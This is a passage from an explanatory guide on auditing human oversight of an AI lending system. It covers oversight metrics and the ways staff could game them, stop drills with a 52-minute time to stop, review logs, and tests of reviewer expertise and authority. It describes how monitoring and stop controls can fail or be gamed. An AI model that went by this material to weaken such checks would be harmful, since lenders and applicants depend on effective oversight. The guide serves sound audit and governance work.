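| Detection rate | Validation | Internal audit | Insert only obvious errors, or warn reviewers |
| False override rate | Validation, with the panel | Internal audit | Stop overriding doubtful cases |
| Review time | Data science | Compliance | Leave files open while doing something else |
| Backlog | Data science | Compliance | Rush reviews, or raise the referral cut-off |
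| Time to escalate | Compliance | Internal audit | Log a problem only once its cause is known |
| Time to stop | Validation | Internal audit | Announce drills in advance |
| Repeated failures | Validation | Internal audit | Record an old fault under a new name |

Average review time can hide rushed reviews even when nobody cheats. If reviewers spend 29 minutes on half the files and one minute on the rest, the average is 15 minutes, which looks reasonable. The lender should therefore also report the share of reviews that last less than five minutes.

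Some measures can be interpreted only together. The model owner could clear the backlog by raising the cut-off, but this would leave more doubtful decisions to the system, so the report should show the backlog next to the number of automated decisions. Reviewers could lower their false override rate by agreeing with the AI more often, but their detection rate would probably fall too.

The time to escalate also needs a defined starting point. When referrals rose to 90 a day, the reviewers met the trigger for escalation after two working days but reported the problem only after ten, so the time to escalate was eight working days. It would have been zero if the compliance officer had started counting when the report arrived.

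The validators measure repeated failures by counting faults that return after someone has closed the finding. If an overnight program replaces reviewers' decisions again, the lender should ask why the repair didn't last and why its tests didn't show this. A manager with a target of no repeated failures might leave findings open to meet it, so the report should also show how long each finding has been open.

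### Stop drills

A stop drill shows whether the people authorised to stop a system can do so in time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends incident drills and concrete failure thresholds at which an organisation withdraws a system or restores an earlier version.

The lender first rehearses on a copy of the system. Then, on a Saturday morning, a validator sends the manager on call a realistic alert that refusals have doubled, without saying that it is a drill. In this illustration, the alert goes out at 10:00 and the manager orders a hold on refusals at 10:12. But the mailing software has already collected a batch of letters, and the last one leaves at 10:52. The time to stop is therefore 52 minutes, although counting only the manager's response would give 12. The letters in the drill were ordinary refusals, but in a real emergency they might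 all have been wrong. The lender releases the held refusals as soon as the drill ends.

The drill should also test the fallback. The ICO suggests having one, such as a switch to manual decisions, and agreeing how long it will last while developers repair the system. The lender's plan relies on manual decisions, but referrals already fill the reviewers' hours, so in practice cases would wait in a queue. The lender should find this out before an emergency.

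A drill can't show whether managers feel safe stopping the system when income is at stake. The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt a system without risk of reprisal. To check this, an auditor would have to look at how the lender treated people who stopped the system outside a drill, including when the stop turned out to be unnecessary.

### Logs that show what the reviewer saw

Suppose the reviewer refuses the electrician's loan, and two days later the electrician uploads a bank statement showing the tool purchase. An auditor who opens the file a year later might think the reviewer was careless for refusing the loan despite the statement, even though the reviewer never saw it.

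The compliance officer's records already include the recommendation, the decision, the reasons and the times. To reconstruct the review, the auditor also needs to know:

- which version of each document was available, and which ones the reviewer opened
- what the screen displayed, in what order, and when the recommendation appeared
- which referral rule and cut-off applied
- how many files were waiting and how much time the reviewer had

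To avoid making more copies of applicants' personal data, the system can store references to dated versions of documents instead of screenshots. An auditor can test the log by choosing 20 closed files and trying to reconstruct what each reviewer saw. If the auditor can't do this for five of them, the lender has a fault to repair, even if all 20 decisions were right.

Good logs also help the lender correct past decisions. The ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again or overturn them, for instance because of one "rogue" reviewer. However, even a complete log can only show that a bank statement was open for six minutes, not that anyone was reading it.

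### Testing expertise, time, evidence and authority

Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer formally supervises a system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They propose testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. They also recommend tracking average review time and the share of inserted errors that reviewers catch. The article is a perspective piece, so it recommends these checks without measuring their effects. The EDPS checklist is meant for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance.

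A 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS gives a reason to test each condition instead of assuming it. In the experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An auditor who checked only that the screen showed an explanation would have counted the explanation as a safeguard.

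The lender can test reviewers' expertise by asking them to decide some files without the AI's recommendation, as the EDPS and the Dutch draft suggest. The validators could test whether time is the problem by allowing 15 minutes for half the inserted files and 25 for the rest, then comparing detection rates. They can test authority by following a sample of overrides to see whether any manager reversed them.

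Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for oversight: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. Validators can sort the 18 errors that reviewers missed in the insertion test by which precondition failed. In this illustration, they study the logs and talk to the reviewers. In seven cases the relevant page was hard to find on the screen, and in six the reviewer ran out of time before opening it. In three the reviewer read the page but misunderstood it, and more training might have helped only with these. In the last two the reviewer saw the error but followed the AI anyway, because a manager had recently complained about overrides.
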